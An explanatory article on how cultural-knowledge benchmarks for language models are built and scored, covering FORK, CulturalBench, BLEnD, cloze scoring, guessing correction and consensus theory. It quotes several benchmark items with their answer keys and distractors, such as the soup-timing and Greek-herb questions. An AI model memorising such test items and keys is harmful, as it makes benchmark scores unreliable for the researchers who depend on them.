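# Cultural knowledge benchmarks for language models: correct answers, distractors and cues to the setting

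## What a cultural knowledge question consists of

A cultural knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to a language model, a program that produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next. The questions cover parts of everyday life, such as meals, weddings and household money, where the correct answer depends on the place. They usually come with a short list of possible answers, so a computer can mark thousands of replies without a human judge. Researchers use the scores to compare models and to see whether a model knows the customs of some places better than those of others.

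### The parts of an item

*FORK* (Palta and Rudinger, 2023), a small test about eating customs, includes a question about when one drinks soup during a meal, with two possible answers, before the main dish or after it. The question is the *stem*. The *setting* is the place or community whose customs decide which answer is correct. The correct option, or *key*, is "before the main dish" if the meal takes place in the United States and "after the main dish" if it takes place in China. The other option is the *distractor*, a wrong answer that should look plausible to someone who does not know the place.

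Moving the meal from one country to the other therefore swaps the correct answer and the distractor without changing the wording of either option. A model that always gives the same answer about soup will be right for one country and wrong for the other.

The item comes in several versions, which differ in how much the stem gives away about the setting:

| Version | Stem | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit marker (US) | While eating in the United States, when does one drink soup? | Before the main dish |
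| Explicit marker (China) | While eating in China, when does one drink soup? | After the main dish |
| Implicit cue (China) | While eating, when does one drink Cantonese seafood soup? | After the main dish |
| Unspecified | While eating, when does one drink soup? | None |

An *explicit marker* states the setting. An *implicit cue* leaves the model to infer it, here from the name of a dish. The *unspecified version* has neither, so no option is correct, but researchers can still record which country's answer the model gives. The culture behind that answer is the model's *default*. The model shows *adaptation* if changing only the setting changes its answer in the right direction.

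Most benchmarks use countries to represent cultures. Palta and Rudinger call this a "coarse-grained proxy", and the Chinese annotators who checked their questions said some customs were followed in other parts of China but not in their own.

### Two ways of scoring a model

In *cloze* scoring nobody asks the model to choose. The researcher appends each option to the stem separately and computes the probability that the model assigns to that continuation. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, define the score of an option *a*, given the stem *x*, as a sum over its tokens:

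score(*a*) = log P(*a*₁ | *x*) + log P(*a*₂ | *x*, *a*₁) + log P(*a*₃ | *x*, *a*₁, *a*₂) + …

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The model receives each option separately, so the order of the options cannot influence the result, but their length can. Each extra token lowers the score, which favors "leave food on the plate" over "finish all the food on your plate", so researchers often divide the score by the option's length. Stock phrases also have an advantage, because a string of words can be probable as English without being probable as an answer, as *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes. One remedy is to subtract the log-probability that the option has without the stem. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, points out that there is no good remedy for an option like "none of the above".

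Alternatively, the researcher can put the stem and all the options into the prompt, usually with letters, and ask the model to choose. The answer is either the letter with the highest probability or the one the model writes. This lets the model compare the options, but it also has to handle the format, and the order of the options may affect its choice. Qian and colleagues found cloze scoring preferable for small models, with letter choice becoming competitive as models grow. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in 141 language varieties with more than 350 contributors, supports both methods, using cloze scoring for models not trained to follow instructions and written answers for the rest.

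Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models under two complete setups, which differed in question format and in how they normalised and averaged the scores. The rankings largely reversed between the setups, with a rank correlation of −0.6 (1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order). Because of the other differences, the question format alone does not explain the reversal. Still, comparing a cloze result for one model with a lettered result for another is not a sound way to judge which model knows more.

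### Chance level and the correction for guessing

A model that guesses at random is right half the time when a question has two options and a quarter of the time when it has four. An accuracy of 60% is therefore poor with two options but fairly good with four.

The usual correction assumes that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among the *L* options on the rest. Its accuracy *p* is then

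*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*L*

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*Lp* − 1)/(*L* − 1).

The value of *k* is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect score. One part of *Global PIQA* consists of translated questions that avoid local customs and have four options. For the other part, contributors wrote two-option questions in their own languages, many of them about local foods and traditions. The best accuracy for Lingala, a Central African language, was 92% on the translated part and 72% on the locally written part, a drop of 20 points. Correcting for guessing gives (4 × 0.92 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.89 and (2 × 0.72 − 1)/1 = 0.44, so the estimated share of questions answered without guessing is about half as large on the locally written part.

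The assumption of even guessing fits cultural items less well, though. On a question about soup in China, a model with an American default gives the American answer instead of guessing at random, so its accuracy can fall below 50%, which makes *k* negative. Qian and colleagues use an equivalent formula to put tests with different chance levels on one scale, and they replace negative values with zero. That is reasonable for their purpose, but on a cultural test it would hide the difference between a model with no knowledge of a place and a model that keeps giving another place's answers.

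### Why researchers wrote separate tests

English tests of common sense existed long before anyone asked whose culture they reflected. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the questions for CommonsenseQA, a well-known multiple-choice test. Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, observe that the questions reflect these workers' backgrounds. Many involve snow or winter sports, which are not part of ordinary life in tropical Indonesia, and the names and places are mostly American. Sometimes the answer marked correct is also specific to a culture. Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024), in *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, selected 200 questions from three English benchmarks because they expected Ghanaians to reject the official answer.

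In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) measured the cultural slant of MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They had annotators review 2,850 of the questions and found that 28% required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. Of the culture labels the annotators assigned, 86.5% were Western and 4% were South Asian, the next largest group. MMLU includes subjects such as US history, so these figures describe school and professional knowledge more than customs such as table manners. They matter here because developers routinely translate MMLU to test models in other languages.

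Translating an item does not change which answer is marked correct. *COPAL-ID* (Wibowo, Fuadi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone attending a wedding. "Wearing suits" is a natural answer in an American context, but in Indonesia "wearing batik", a patterned cloth, is probably better. A faithful Indonesian translation would still have "wearing suits" as the correct answer. Translators can adapt the content, and *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022) notes that they have to decide whether and how to modify foods, rituals and social expectations. Leaving those decisions to a model gives mixed results. When Putri and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo adapt CommonsenseQA to Indonesia, it sensibly replaced "snow" with volcanic ashfall, but it also relied heavily on one local animal, the komodo.

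Wibowo and colleagues instead had Indonesians write new items about life in Jakarta, each with two options, and compared models' scores on these with their scores on a translated English test of the same format. ChatGPT scored 90.8% on the translated test and 76.7% on the local one, while GPT-4 scored 97.2% and 92.1%. People familiar with Jakarta scored about 95% on the local items. Both models predate 2025, and the local test also covers idioms and abbreviations, so customs account for only part of the drop. The drop is consistent with translated tests overstating local knowledge.

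More recent evidence suggests that the complaint applies to some subjects more than others. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ran 29 models on translated MMLU and on tests written locally in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They checked whether the translated score helped predict the local one after accounting for model size and general language skill. It helped for Swedish entrance and licensing exams, whose content overlaps with MMLU, but not significantly for a test of facts about Sweden. That test was also the only one without answer options, so its format may be partly responsible. A translated benchmark therefore seems good enough for chemistry or medicine, but a developer who wants to test knowledge of local life needs questions from people who live there.

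### The 2020 atlas and FORK

Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson made an early attempt to collect such knowledge in *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning* (2020). They surveyed people in the United States and India about six rituals: birth, coming of age, weddings, funerals, new year and birthdays. They picked rituals that many cultures share under a common name, since asking a Hindu about Passover customs would make no sense. Respondents described where each event happens, how long it lasts and who the important people are. Americans said a wedding takes a few hours and has fewer than 100 guests, while Indians reported several days and several hundred guests. Americans also said a funeral takes a few hours, while Indians said it takes 13 days.

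The survey drew only 77 responses, with as few as five per ritual in each country, and the researchers treated the differences as qualitative. It had no distractors and did not score a model, so it was not a test. But "How long does a wedding last?" is a stem whose correct answer differs by setting, and a test-maker would only need to add the options.

FORK, Palta and Rudinger's test of cultural knowledge about food, has 184 questions. Each has one answer that fits the United States and one that fits another country. Palta wrote them by hand from web searches, blog posts and travel guides. The setting is missing from 31 questions, implied by a cue in 70, and explicit in the stem of 83. China, the United States, Japan and India account for 169 questions. Two people from each of the United States, China and India checked the questions. The Indian pair agreed on only 76% of theirs, largely because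 tipping customs vary within India.

The seven models in the study were small by later standards and were all relatives of BERT, a 2018 model that researchers adapt to particular tasks through further training. When the question gave no setting, six of the seven chose the American answer more often than not, and RoBERTa-large did so in 90% of cases. When the question stated the setting, RoBERTa-large answered all 13 American questions correctly but only 23% of the 70 that named another place, such as China or Japan. It still gave the American answer to the rest. With two options, 23% correct is a *k* of about −0.54.

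RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of the same model, was an exception to the pattern. It did better on explicit questions about other countries (64%) than on those about the United States (38%). Many questions also repeat a template with a different dish or city, so a model that gets one wrong will tend to get the others wrong too, which makes the samples effectively smaller than the question counts. Palta and Rudinger point to the American texts from which the models first learned English as the cause of the American slant. Some of it may also have come from the answer keys of CommonsenseQA, because they trained all seven models on that benchmark before testing them.

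These figures are out of date as a measure of what models know. On the locally written part of *Global PIQA*, which also has two options per question, some proprietary models from 2026 average more than 90% across languages, but the best result for Sundanese, which has 34 million speakers in Indonesia, was 70%, or a *k* of 0.4. These newer results don't show whether the default has changed, because a question in Sundanese indicates its setting through the language, while FORK's unspecified questions were in English, which people speak in many places.

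## When an answer counts as correct for a culture

FORK's soup question has a correct answer only because people in China tend to drink soup at one point in the meal and Americans at another. A test-maker can look this up in a travel guide, as Palta did, but the guide's author must have learned it by watching or asking people. The evidence for a correct answer is therefore *consensus*, agreement among members of the culture. This doesn't settle how many people have to agree, or what to do when too few do.

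Anthropologists faced the same problem decades earlier, since a fieldworker in an unfamiliar place knows neither the answers to her questions nor which informants know them. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement among informants. In the paper's example, tennis players agree with each other about the game more than non-players do, because players draw on the same knowledge while non-players' guesses vary.

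### Recovering an answer key from agreement

The theory makes three assumptions. First, one answer key applies to the whole group. Second, informants answer independently, so they agree only through shared knowledge or luck. Third, all questions are equally difficult, and each informant knows a fixed share *D* of the answers. On the remaining questions, the informant guesses evenly among the *L* options. *D* is the same quantity as *k* in the correction for guessing, but computing *k* requires a known answer key, and here the key is unknown.

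Two informants who know shares *D*₁ and *D*₂ can give the same answer in several ways:

- Both know it, with probability *D*₁*D*₂.
- One knows it and the other guesses it, with probability *D*₁(1 − *D*₂)/*L* + *D*₂(1 − *D*₁)/*L*.
- Both guess and happen to pick the same option, right or wrong, with probability (1 − *D*₁)(1 − *D*₂)/*L*.

Adding these up gives the expected rate of agreement *m*:

*m* = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/*L*

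and solving for the product gives

*D*₁*D*₂ = (*Lm* − 1)/(*L* − 1).

Suppose two people agree on 70% of a set of four-option questions. Then *D*₁*D*₂ = (4 × 0.7 − 1)/3 = 0.6. Each may know about 77% of the answers, or one may know all of them and the other 60%. Adding a third person makes it possible to calculate each person's value. If the same calculation gives 0.375 for the first and third person and 0.4 for the second and third, then *D*₁² = 0.6 × 0.375/0.4 = 0.5625. So *D*₁ is 0.75, *D*₂ is 0.8 and *D*₃ is 0.5. With more than three people, there are more pairs than unknowns, and the researcher looks for the values that fit best.

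The estimates then serve as weights. In one example from Romney and colleagues, four students had estimated shares of 0.91, 0.77, 0.37 and 0.13. When the student with the highest share disagreed with the other three on a true-false question, the two answers were almost equally probable, although a majority vote would have chosen the three students' answer.

To check the method, Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true-false questions of general knowledge. They used only the agreement among the students' answers to estimate what share of the questions each student knew, and these estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. The method also recovered the right answer to every question but one. Most students wrongly believed that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton, and the method treats a widely shared answer as correct even when it is false.

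For *Spartacus*, the correct answer is a matter of fact, whatever the majority says. Whether that is also true of a cultural question depends on its stem. When Weller asked 24 people in a Guatemalan town which diseases were contagious, 17 said polio was not. That is medically wrong, but it is the majority answer if the question is what people in the town believed. A benchmark writer has to make clear whether a stem is about the facts or about what people believe.

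### Checking that there is one key to recover

The assumption of a single answer key can be tested. If it holds, the corrected agreement between any two people is the product of their two shares. For four people, multiplying the figure for persons 1 and 2 by the figure for persons 3 and 4 must then give the same result as pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, because both equal *D*₁*D*₂*D*₃*D*₄. If persons 1 and 2 follow one custom and persons 3 and 4 another, with corrected agreement of 0.6 within each pair and zero between the pairs, the first calculation gives 0.36 and the second gives 0, so no set of shares can produce these agreement figures.

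For larger groups, Romney and colleagues use factor analysis, which finds how many separate patterns it takes to account for all the agreements. If the group has one answer key, one pattern should be several times stronger than the next, and everyone should contribute positively to it.

In the Guatemalan interviews, the answers about contagion pass the test, but those about the type of medicine needed fail. On contagion, the first pattern accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%, and all 24 people agreed about nine of the 27 diseases. Weller also asked whether each disease needed "hot" or "cold" medicine, a distinction from folk medicine. Here the first two patterns accounted for 23% and 20%, and the answers of 11 of the 23 people who responded ran against the first pattern. With those 11 removed, the remaining 12 still had no dominant pattern. Romney and colleagues conclude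 that the informants did not share a coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

A test-maker who took the most popular answer for each disease would have produced a key that looked like any other, without noticing that there was no shared belief behind it. For cancer, for example, the vote on cold medicine was 12 to 11.

### How benchmarks turn votes into keys

Makers of cultural benchmarks generally count annotators' votes on each question separately. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) put the same 500 questions to people in 16 countries and regions, usually with five people answering each question in each place. Most of these annotators had spent more than half their lives in the country or region they answered for. The most popular answer received 3.16 votes on average.

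Myung and colleagues define a correct answer differently for their two formats. In the short-answer format, a model's answer is correct if it matches one that any annotator gave. In the multiple-choice format, the correct option is the answer with the most votes from annotators, and they drop a question if every answer has only one vote. An answer that only one annotator gave can therefore count as correct in the short-answer format but not in the multiple-choice format, where two votes may be enough.

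*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) keeps a question only if at least four out of five people from the region tick the same option. Annotators wrote more than 3,600 four-option questions about their own cultures with the help of an AI system, and the researchers discarded those that did not concern a particular region. For each region, they then recruited five people by nationality and by where they had lived before the age of 18. These people could tick several options, say they did not know, or say the question had no correct answer. The final benchmark has 1,696 questions on 45 countries and regions, across 17 topics from greetings to the workplace.

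Four votes out of five are strong evidence for an answer if a single answer key applies to all five people. Suppose each person knows 70% of the answers to four-option questions and guesses the rest at random. Each then picks the right option with probability 0.775 and any given wrong one with probability 0.075. A four-to-one split is therefore (0.775/0.075)³, or about 1,100, times as likely if the four are right as if the fifth is. The small number of voters is thus less of a problem than it looks, provided that they differ only in how much they know.

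Suppose 60% of a population follows one custom, 40% follows another, and everyone reports their own. If a question needs at least four matching votes out of five to pass, five randomly chosen people will give the majority custom enough votes about 34% of the time. If 80% follow the majority custom, the figure is 74%. A question that passes may therefore describe nearly everyone or a modest majority, and we can't tell which from the votes on that question alone.

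### The Easy and Hard versions of CulturalBench

Chiu and colleagues score the same questions in two ways. In the Easy version, a model chooses one of four options. In the Hard version, the model sees each option separately, judges whether it correctly answers the question, and earns the point only if all four judgements are right. For a question about what Singaporeans use to reserve seats in public, the correct answer is packets of tissues, and a model that also accepts a book gets no point. Random guessing earns the point on 6.25% (0.5⁴) of the Hard questions.

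They made the Hard version because they suspected that models could answer the Easy one by guessing. To test this, they converted each option and the country's name into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and picked the option whose embedding was closest to that of the country's name. This rule doesn't use the question, yet it picked the correct answer 40.4% of the time.

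The results below are for a selection of the 29 models, most of them from 2024:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 6.25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 84.3% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.2% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| o1 | 89.6% | 61.4% |
| Humans | 92.4% | 92.4% |

The best model was OpenAI's o1, with a Hard score of 61.5% according to the abstract. The abstract lists the lowest Hard score as 28.7%, but the detailed results include a score of 21.2% for Mixtral 8x7B.

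Part of the 31-point gap between o1 and people comes from the scoring rule, which requires all four judgements on a question to be right. If a model makes four independent judgements and gets each right 88.6% of the time, it gets all four right about 61.5% of the time (0.886⁴). By the same calculation, the human score of 92.4% corresponds to about 98% per judgement. The gap per judgement is then about nine points, although the model still makes between five and six times as many errors as people do.

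Judgements about the same question are unlikely to be fully independent, so 88.6% is an illustration rather than an estimate. The true figure can't be above roughly 90%, because each failed question contains at least one wrong judgement out of four, and it could be much lower if a model's errors are concentrated in the same questions. Accuracy per judgement is also a weak measure because a model that always replied "false" would be right three times out of four on a question with one correct answer.

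A model can pick the best of four answers just by ranking them, but in the Hard version it judges each answer separately, so it also needs a threshold for how common a practice must be before "true" is the right reply. This may explain why DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 405B were within a point of each other on the Easy version but 13 points apart on the Hard one. They found the right option about equally often, so a difference in cultural knowledge is not the obvious explanation.

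On a question with one correct answer, at least four of the five voters agree with the key, because the benchmark excludes questions with less agreement. A human score is therefore a fair baseline only if it comes from people who did not set the key.

All these models are old by now. On the Easy version, o1 was already within three points of the human score, so that version would probably no longer separate the best models from people. The Hard scores come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they don't show how current models compare with people.

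Comparisons between single countries are unreliable because the benchmark has few questions about each, such as 35 about the United States and 19 about Canada. With 35 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is about eight percentage points. Averages for larger regions are more stable. On the Hard version, the models did best on North America (57.9%) and worst on the Middle East (37.8%).

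### Questions with several correct answers

Some questions about a culture have more than one correct answer. Chiu and colleagues give the example of asking what utensil Chinese people usually use every day. Chopsticks are the obvious answer, but people also use spoons, depending on the dish. Because annotators could tick several options, 142 of the 1,696 questions have more than one correct answer. In the Easy version, the options for these questions are combinations such as "(i) and (iv)". In the Hard version, more than one of the four judgements should be "true".

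Models' average Hard score was 49.6% on questions with one correct answer but only 20.9% on questions with several. The difference was 45.5 points for o1 and 6.1 for people. Chiu and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to choose the most typical answer and reject the rest.

That is plausible, but the word "usually" allows another explanation. A model may have learned that Chinese people eat soup with spoons and still accept only chopsticks as an answer to what they *usually* use. Under the voting rule, "spoon" is correct if four of the five annotators tick it. If only three do, it counts as false, and a model that accepts it gets the whole question wrong even though most of the local annotators agreed with it. Some of the errors in the Hard version could be of this kind, and counting the votes for the rejected options would show how many.

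Researchers could instead give partial credit by comparing the model's confidence in each option with the share of people who chose it. Chiu and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more than 90% confident in about 92% of its judgements, and concluded that using probabilities would not change the results much. This doesn't rule out scoring against the human shares, which would, arguably rightly, penalize a model that is 99% sure about a custom on which the local population is split.

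### The case against keys set by vote

The broadest criticism comes from anthropology. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 benchmarks and finds six recurring faults. Researchers draw on online platforms with mostly Western and urban users, treat countries as cultures, treat a few annotators as representative of a whole group, reduce moral reasoning to survey scales, assume consensus where people disagree, and present situations without their context. The reviewers picked the benchmarks by hand and don't claim that the sample is representative. They fault CulturalBench only for its platform and its use of annotators. It is a little surprising that they don't also fault it for assuming consensus or equating countries with cultures, since its makers chose the correct answers by majority vote and recruited the voters by country.

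Choosing the correct answer by majority vote assumes that people who disagree with the majority are mistaken. Consensus theory makes the same assumption, so it treats someone who follows a different custom as knowing less. Romney and colleagues admit that their model fails when informants hold firm but different answers, and say that such data need another kind of model. AlKhamissi and colleagues consider disagreement a normal part of cultural life, and say that a benchmark that treats it as noise gives a false picture. Averaging also hides disagreement. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), which tests whether models' answers suit Arab culture, averages three annotators' ratings of each answer, so ratings of 1, 3 and 5 produce the same score as three ratings of 3.

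Some evidence also suggests that models exaggerate agreement. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied consensus theory to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and attitudes. The study had ten models answer as people from each of ten countries, with six prompts per model, and compared the answers with those of real respondents. On corruption, the models' consensus answers matched the human ones on at least 80% of the questions, but the models agreed with each other more than people did. On happiness, the models agreed less than people did in the five more ethnically homogeneous countries. Some of the extra agreement may be an artefact, because sixty answers from ten models are not independent of one another.

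Pothugunta and Lalor also point out that a model can score higher than people on this kind of "competence" without knowing the culture better, because the score measures only how closely answers match the majority's. Likewise, a model with a perfect benchmark score would give answers more typical of the country than those of almost anyone who lives there.

Chiu and colleagues reply that they had little choice about the number of voters. Prolific, their recruitment platform, had fewer than 30 active annotators from Bangladesh. They tried to compensate by setting a strict threshold, letting voters tick several options, and giving them two ways to decline to answer. Myung and colleagues concede that five people, sometimes from the same locality, may not represent a country, and call their dataset a starting point. These replies are a reasonable answer to the complaint about numbers, but they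 don't answer the complaint about dissent, because a strict threshold removes disputed questions instead of recording the dispute. This leaves a narrower claim, that the questions cover customs on which most of the local voters agreed.

AlKhamissi and colleagues would prefer benchmarks that accept several answers and record who disagrees and why. This is harder to do with multiple-choice questions, because a random guess succeeds half the time if two of the four options are correct. Short-answer questions suit the proposal better. BLEnD already follows it in part by accepting any annotator's answer, but it does not record which group gave which answer.

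Another premise is that a country is the right group to poll. In *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, a survey of 127 publications, Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2025) found that most work relies on standard languages or national borders. They mention tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north. If the country were evenly split and five randomly chosen people voted, at least four would say "sweet" 19% of the time and "salty" another 19% of the time. The question would therefore pass CulturalBench's threshold more than a third of the time, and chance would decide which answer counted as correct.

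A national vote can also exclude regional customs. Questions about Wales first failed in CulturalBench because voters from elsewhere in the United Kingdom said they did not know the answer. Chiu and colleagues then had people living in Wales check the Welsh questions. They did the same for some groups in the United States, but for most other countries Prolific did not let them select people so narrowly. BLEnD includes some regions within countries, such as Assam, West Java and Northern Nigeria. Money and better recruitment could therefore probably solve most of this problem, at least where the relevant groups are known in advance. Where they are not, the single-key test can help, but it needs the same people to answer many questions on one topic.

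Customs also change after the vote that sets the answer key, so a keyed answer can become outdated. CulturalBench has a question about the age at which Germans commonly marry, with "in their mid-30s" and "in their early 20s" among the options. Fifty years ago, "in their early 20s" would have been the better answer, at least for women. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend repeating the annotation over time. Over the few years in which researchers use a benchmark, this matters less for table manners than for laws, prices or school rules. Giving the date of the vote and asking annotators again when a question looks outdated would deal with most cases.

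An answer can be correct for a culture only if the question applies there. Asking which dishes people in Northern Nigeria eat at Thanksgiving assumes that they celebrate an American holiday that isn't part of the calendar there. The problem grows when researchers reuse questions across cultures. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026) extended BLEnD to 17 more languages, mostly by translating the existing questions, and gives the example of asking a Bulgarian about the Mid-Autumn Festival, an East Asian holiday. Its annotators could reply that a question did not apply to their culture.

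BLEnD's annotators could also mark a question as not applicable, or say that they didn't know the answer. They said they didn't know most often in Northern Nigeria, and more often for sports and holidays than for other topics. Myung and colleagues suspect that some of those sports and holidays are not familiar everywhere. For the multiple-choice version, they removed a question from all 16 places if annotators in any one of them had marked it as not applicable. This keeps the comparison between places fair, but it also removes questions about what is distinctive to a place, such as a holiday that only some countries celebrate.

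Users sometimes ask about a custom that doesn't exist where they think it does, and the helpful reply is to say so. A benchmark that removes inapplicable questions also can't measure whether a model does this. A test that kept these questions could use the annotators' "does not apply" replies as its answer key.

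## How the wrong answers are chosen

Local people's votes decide which option is correct, but how much a model needs to know to choose it depends on the wrong options. When asked for the most common herb in Greek cooking, a model needs almost no knowledge of Greece to choose oregano over sugar, but it needs more to choose oregano over thyme. If the test-maker chose each wrong option to match a particular mistake, a wrong answer also suggests which mistake the model made.

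### Six sources of distractors

Distractors in cultural tests come from roughly six sources:

| Source | Mistake it reveals | Mistake it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer of another culture | Confusing the two places, or ignoring the setting | False beliefs about the place itself |
| Habit of a dominant culture, usually the US | Falling back on a default | Confusing the place with anywhere else |
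| Practice of a neighbouring group | Knowing the region but not the group | A default to a distant culture |
| Stereotype of the place | Naming its best-known dish or festival whatever the question | Confusing the place with another |
| Option that is wrong everywhere | Misreading the question | All cultural mistakes |
| Machine-written filler | Depends on what the machine wrote | Usually all cultural mistakes |

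In FORK, one of the two options is always American, so a wrong answer to a question about China suggests that the model defaulted to American culture. The same question can't be used to detect a model that confuses China with Japan, unless the Japanese and American answers are the same.

A wrong answer taken from a neighbouring country is harder to reject than one from a distant country. When Myung and colleagues asked BLEnD's annotators which street food people like, tofu rice received four votes in North Korea, and *tteokbokki*, a dish of stir-fried rice cakes, received four in South Korea. Rice cakes would make a good distractor for a question about North Korea, because a model that has learned only about the South would choose them. A model that has learned anything about Korea would be unlikely to choose hot dogs, the top American answer.

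Stereotypes are probably underused. Myung and colleagues took short answers by GPT-4 that automatic marking had rejected, 120 for each place, and asked local reviewers what was wrong with them. For some of the places, the reviewers put these shares of the answers down to stereotypes or to another country's point of view:

| Place | Stereotypical | Another country's view |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 48.3% | 4.2% |
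| West Java | 21.7% | 1.7% |
| Assam | 19.2% | 1.7% |
| Azerbaijan | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| North Korea | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Spain | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| United States | 0.8% | 2.5% |

In Ethiopia, West Java and Assam, stereotyped answers were more than ten times as common as answers that fitted another country. GPT-4 repeatedly answered food questions with *seblak*, a well-known West Javanese dish, and it invented a "Bihu Tournament" in Assam, named after the region's main festival. A test that takes all its distractors from other countries includes no local stereotypes for such a model to choose wrongly. The habit may even help the model, because the only option that sounds West Javanese is likely to be correct.

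A stereotype can be a distractor only for a question where it is the wrong answer. Four Algerian annotators answered "couscous" when asked about street food (the Arabic question can also mean "traditional dishes"), but the Algerian review of GPT-4's answers rejected the claim that couscous is a common picnic food. A test with both questions would expose a model that answers "couscous" to every question about Algerian food.

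An option that is wrong everywhere can serve as a control. A model that picks it has probably misunderstood the question, so its other wrong answers may not be cultural mistakes either. But such options also make guessing easier for a model that can rule them out. If it can discard one of four options, it guesses right a third of the time, and if it can discard two, half the time. The correction for guessing assumes that the model guesses among all four, so a model that can discard two but knows none of the answers would be scored as knowing a third of them.

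### BLEnD, from question to options

BLEnD uses other countries' correct answers wherever it can and machine-written filler where it can't. Myung and colleagues built it in these steps:

1. At least two people from each place wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics, with instructions to avoid stereotypes. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that suited only one country. They turned the remaining 500 into templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", and replaced "your country" with the name of each place.
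2. Five people from each place answered each question in their own words, giving up to three short answers. If someone didn't know, the researchers asked another person, and stopped once more than five people had said they didn't know.
3. One or two local reviewers removed answers that rested on a misunderstanding, merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep", and translated everything into English. The result was a list of answers with vote counts.
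4. For the multiple-choice version, the researchers took the answer with the most votes as the key. Where there were several correct answers, they made a separate version of the question for each.
5. As possible distractors, they collected every answer that had at least two votes in another place. They then removed any that resembled an answer from the place in question, including answers with a single vote. GPT-4 made these comparisons. It had to treat two answers as the same if they meant the same thing or if one included the other, like "fruit" and "apple", but not if they were separate members of a category, like "banana" and "apple".
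6. They combined the remaining distractors in every possible set of three, with at most one from each place. If fewer than three were left, GPT-4 wrote the rest.

One of the resulting questions is which spice or herb is most common in dishes from Greece. The correct answer is oregano. The distractors are black pepper, an American answer; cumin, a Chinese answer; and epazote, a herb that Mexican annotators named.

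A model that picks black pepper may be giving the American answer, but pepper is used in so many countries that this isn't clear evidence of an American default. Picking cumin is even harder to interpret, since few people would think of it as typically Chinese. Epazote is rare outside Mexican cooking, so a model can rule it out without knowing anything about Greece. None of the three distractors would seem plausible to a reader of Greek recipes, as dill or mint would. To get the item right, a model only needs to associate Greece with oregano, which it could learn from any collection of English recipes.

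Black pepper may also be a correct answer, since Greek cooks use it. It could pass the filter in step 5 only if none of the Greek annotators had mentioned it. If 20% of Greeks would name pepper when asked, the chance that five randomly chosen people all leave it out is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The filter is therefore good at removing popular answers but lets through many that a sizeable minority would give.

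The review of GPT-4's rejected answers supports this worry. Reviewers gave an answer full marks if it applied to people in their country generally and half marks if it applied only in some contexts. The rejected answers about the United Kingdom scored 82.5%, those about Greece 56%, and those about Ethiopia 28%. Some of these answers had probably failed the automatic marking only because of their wording. GPT-4's answers were also attempts at the correct answer, so they were more likely to be acceptable than answers borrowed from other countries. Even so, an answer's absence from five people's lists is weak evidence that it is wrong. CulturalBench has an advantage here because its voters saw all four options and could tick more than one, whereas BLEnD's Greek annotators never saw the distractors.

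Combining the distractors in every way also gives some questions far more weight than others. A question with three usable distractors yields one item, one with five yields 10, and one with eight yields 56. The 500 templates produced 37,557 multiple-choice items, of which 3,699 are about Iran. Holidays and leisure account for 58% of the Iranian items (2,135) but only 18% of the original questions (92 of 500). A simple average over the Iranian items is therefore mostly a score for holidays and leisure. It also looks more precise than it is, because many items repeat the same question and correct answer.

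### BLEnD's scores in 2024

GPT-4 was the best model overall in the original study. These are some of its results in English, with the multiple-choice score also corrected for guessing:

| Place | Short answer | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.2% | 93.3% | 91% |
| Greece | 68.7% | 86.7% | 82% |
| West Java | 55.7% | 87.9% | 84% |
| Ethiopia | 46.0% | 66.5% | 55% |
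| Northern Nigeria | 37.7% | 76.4% | 69% |

Guessing explains only a small part of the difference between the formats. Myung and colleagues attribute the higher multiple-choice scores to removing questions without a well-defined answer. Easy distractors are another likely cause, particularly for West Java, where GPT-4's score rose from 56% to 84% even after the correction. The most West Javanese-sounding option will often be right when the others come from places such as Mexico and Greece. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewers found the most stereotypes in GPT-4's answers about Ethiopia, where the gain was much smaller.

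The models' average scores for each place on the English short-answer questions and on the multiple-choice items had a correlation of 0.98, so the two formats rank the places in nearly the same order. The multiple-choice scores therefore show reasonably well which places a model knows least about, but they are a poor measure of how much it knows about any of them.

### Revising questions against a model

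BLEnD's distractors are answers that other people gave. Question writers can instead watch a model respond and look for options that mislead it. *CulturalTeaming* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for doing this, which about 45 students tried in one-hour workshops. They wrote 252 questions on 34 cultures, which formed an early version of CulturalBench.

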